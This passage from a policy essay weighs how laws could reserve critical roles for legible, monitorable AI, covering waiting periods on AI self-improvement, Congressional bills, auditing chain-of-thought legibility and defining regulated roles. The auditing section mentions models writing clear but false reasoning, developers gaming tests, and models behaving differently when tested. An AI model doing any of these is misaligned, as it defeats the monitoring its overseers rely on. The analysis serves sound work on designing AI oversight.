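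Riggs Smith hopes that the first company with a working legible product will lobby for a law that requires one. The company would have a strong motive, since the law would shut out its competitors. Anthropic's recent conduct is a reason for caution. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill much weaker than one already before Congress, despite presenting itself as the company that pushes for tough rules. However, Anthropic had no legible product for such a law to protect, so its conduct isn't a direct test of Riggs Smith's idea.

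### Limits on the pace of frontier development

Amodei argued in September 2026 that developers should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a broader limit on frontier progress. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one.

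The wait matters for roles with a deadline, such as alignment research, because it postpones the deadline. It wouldn't make a legible grid controller cheaper or better. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added the wait to the latest forecasting model from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are fairly short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

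In an earlier example, a legible system needed 12 months for a job that an unconstrained one could do in six, and faster progress elsewhere brought the deadline forward to ten months. The table adds the two delays to that deadline, assuming the deadline is the arrival of superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Deadline | Legible system's results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 2 months late |
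| 14 days | 11.2 months | About 3 weeks late |
| 60 days | 14.1 months | About 2 months early |

A 60-day wait could let a legible project that is running slightly late finish in time, but it wouldn't help one that needed three years. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the wait wouldn't add that much time.

The wait may not help a legible researcher keep the role, either. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, but according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it can use the new model for safety and security work during those 14 days. If a law made the same exception, a lab could put its strongest unconstrained model on alignment research immediately. That may be good for safety, since alignment research would get the new model before capabilities research. But reserving any of that work for legible systems would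 require a separate rule.

Anthropic's choice of 14 days also shows how little a company may be willing to do alone. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the choice of 14 days over the recommended 60 to 90 to commercial pressure, and reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait over time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days grossly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude follow once self-improvement takes off, as he assumes, the waits would total 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

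Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. A law that made every American developer wait would not change which of them is ahead, so each could accept a longer delay.

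The last of Amodei's five elements could do more for legibility. Parekh describes it as capability thresholds that would block a model unless its safety and security had improved to match. If a regulator counted monitorability as part of safety, developers would have to keep their models readable as the models became more capable. Amodei writes that keeping control of a model depends partly on how well people can look inside it.

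### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

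Public summaries of these bills don't describe any duty to make AI legible. For instance, the sponsors' July summary of the FRONTIER Act, which they have since revised, lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Safety groups haven't made legibility a minimum demand either. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked for binding standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to add stricter rules.

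A regulator that can block models could still refuse one because nobody can follow its reasoning. But that condition would apply to all frontier models, so it wouldn't reserve particular roles. Once the regulator approved a model, an electricity company could use it for any job that other laws allowed. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could reserve roles in its own power stations and hospitals without waiting for Congress.

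### Finding a measure that developers can't game

All of these instruments except liability and the waiting period need a way to decide which systems count as legible. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who had to certify legibility could choose from several tests, but none of them is sufficient.

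The test by Emmons and colleagues is the easiest to run, because anyone can give its published instructions to a capable language model and have it score the legibility and coverage of a chain of thought. But a model that wrote a clear, complete and false account of its reasoning could get full marks. Because the instructions are public, a developer could also train a model until it scored well.

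Anwar and colleagues distinguish three ways in which monitoring can fail. The text may lack the information an overseer needs, it may contain that information in a form nobody can understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from a clear statement. An auditor would have to test for all three. Korbak and colleagues suggest changing a chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes too, because text that has no effect on the answer may not be part of how the model reached it. They also suggest measuring how well a model reasons without writing out its steps, and putting agents in situations where they might misbehave and checking whether monitors detect it.

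A developer whose model falls short of the standard can still pass a fair test by trying enough times. Suppose a monitor must catch 90% of the model's misbehaviour, and an auditor checks this on 50 secret cases. If the monitor really catches 80%, the model has about a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the developer submits 20 slightly different versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The auditor therefore has to limit the number of attempts or use much larger tests, and replace any cases that leak. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

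Someone also has to choose the 90% figure, and the right one depends on the job. A monitor with many false alarms might be good enough where an agent can easily try again, but useless where the agent has to act immediately.

For a simple controller in a fixed-standard role, the regulator may be able to avoid these problems by requiring a formal proof. A proof checker either accepts the proof or rejects it, so the developer gains nothing by making it look convincing. The regulator would still have to choose the right property to prove. Requiring a proof is much more practical for a railway signal than for an AI that does alignment research, so the roles that are easiest to keep competitive are also the easiest to regulate.

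### Drawing a boundary that lasts

A law that reserved "controlling the electric grid" for legible AI would cover a program that opens circuit breakers. It might not cover one that forecasts demand, even if operators ran every power station strictly according to its forecasts. A regulator could instead define the role by its effects and include any AI whose output can change the state of the grid without an independent check.

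A broader definition is harder to evade, but it also covers more work. If legible AI costs ten times as much, requiring it for work that makes up 1% of AI spending would raise total spending by 9%, and requiring it for 5% would raise the total by 45%. Operators would press for exemptions long before the increase reached 45%. The regulator can keep the definition narrower by leaving out work that people can check independently.

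Advice is especially hard to regulate, because an operator can leave a legible system officially in charge while following an unconstrained one. If an inspector found that the operator had sided with the unconstrained system in 105 of 108 disagreements, the regulator could treat that system as doing the reserved job. But the inspector would need a record of every AI the staff consulted, including any on their own phones.

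Numerical limits create a different loophole. If only payments above $1 million had to go through a legible system, someone could split a $10 million payment into eleven smaller ones. American law makes it a crime to split up cash deposits to keep them from being reported to the government, and a regulator could similarly treat linked payments as one. No list of roles will stay complete, so the regulator also needs the power to add a role without waiting for a new law.

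### Rivals who don't have to comply

A rule's reach also depends on the role. A country can decide which systems run its own railways and power stations, wherever the developers are based. Every operator in that market then has the same extra costs, and a foreign company can't undercut them with an unreadable controller. This works even for models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, because the regulator can put the duty on the operator rather than the developer and inspect the operator's control room.

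The same law could do harm in roles where the AI faces an opponent, because it would limit a hospital to legible AI for its defence while criminals abroad can attack with stronger AI. The regulator could instead reserve only the final control of critical equipment for legible AI and let the hospital choose its own defences, but legible systems would then lose the role of defending the hospital.

Deadline roles are the most exposed, because a developer in another country can bring the deadline forward. Amodei opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If only American companies observed the 60-day wait, and the whole 126-day delay came out of their lead, they would lose between a third and two thirds of it. Once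 the lead was gone, a Chinese developer could set the deadline, and a longer American wait would give legible researchers no more time.
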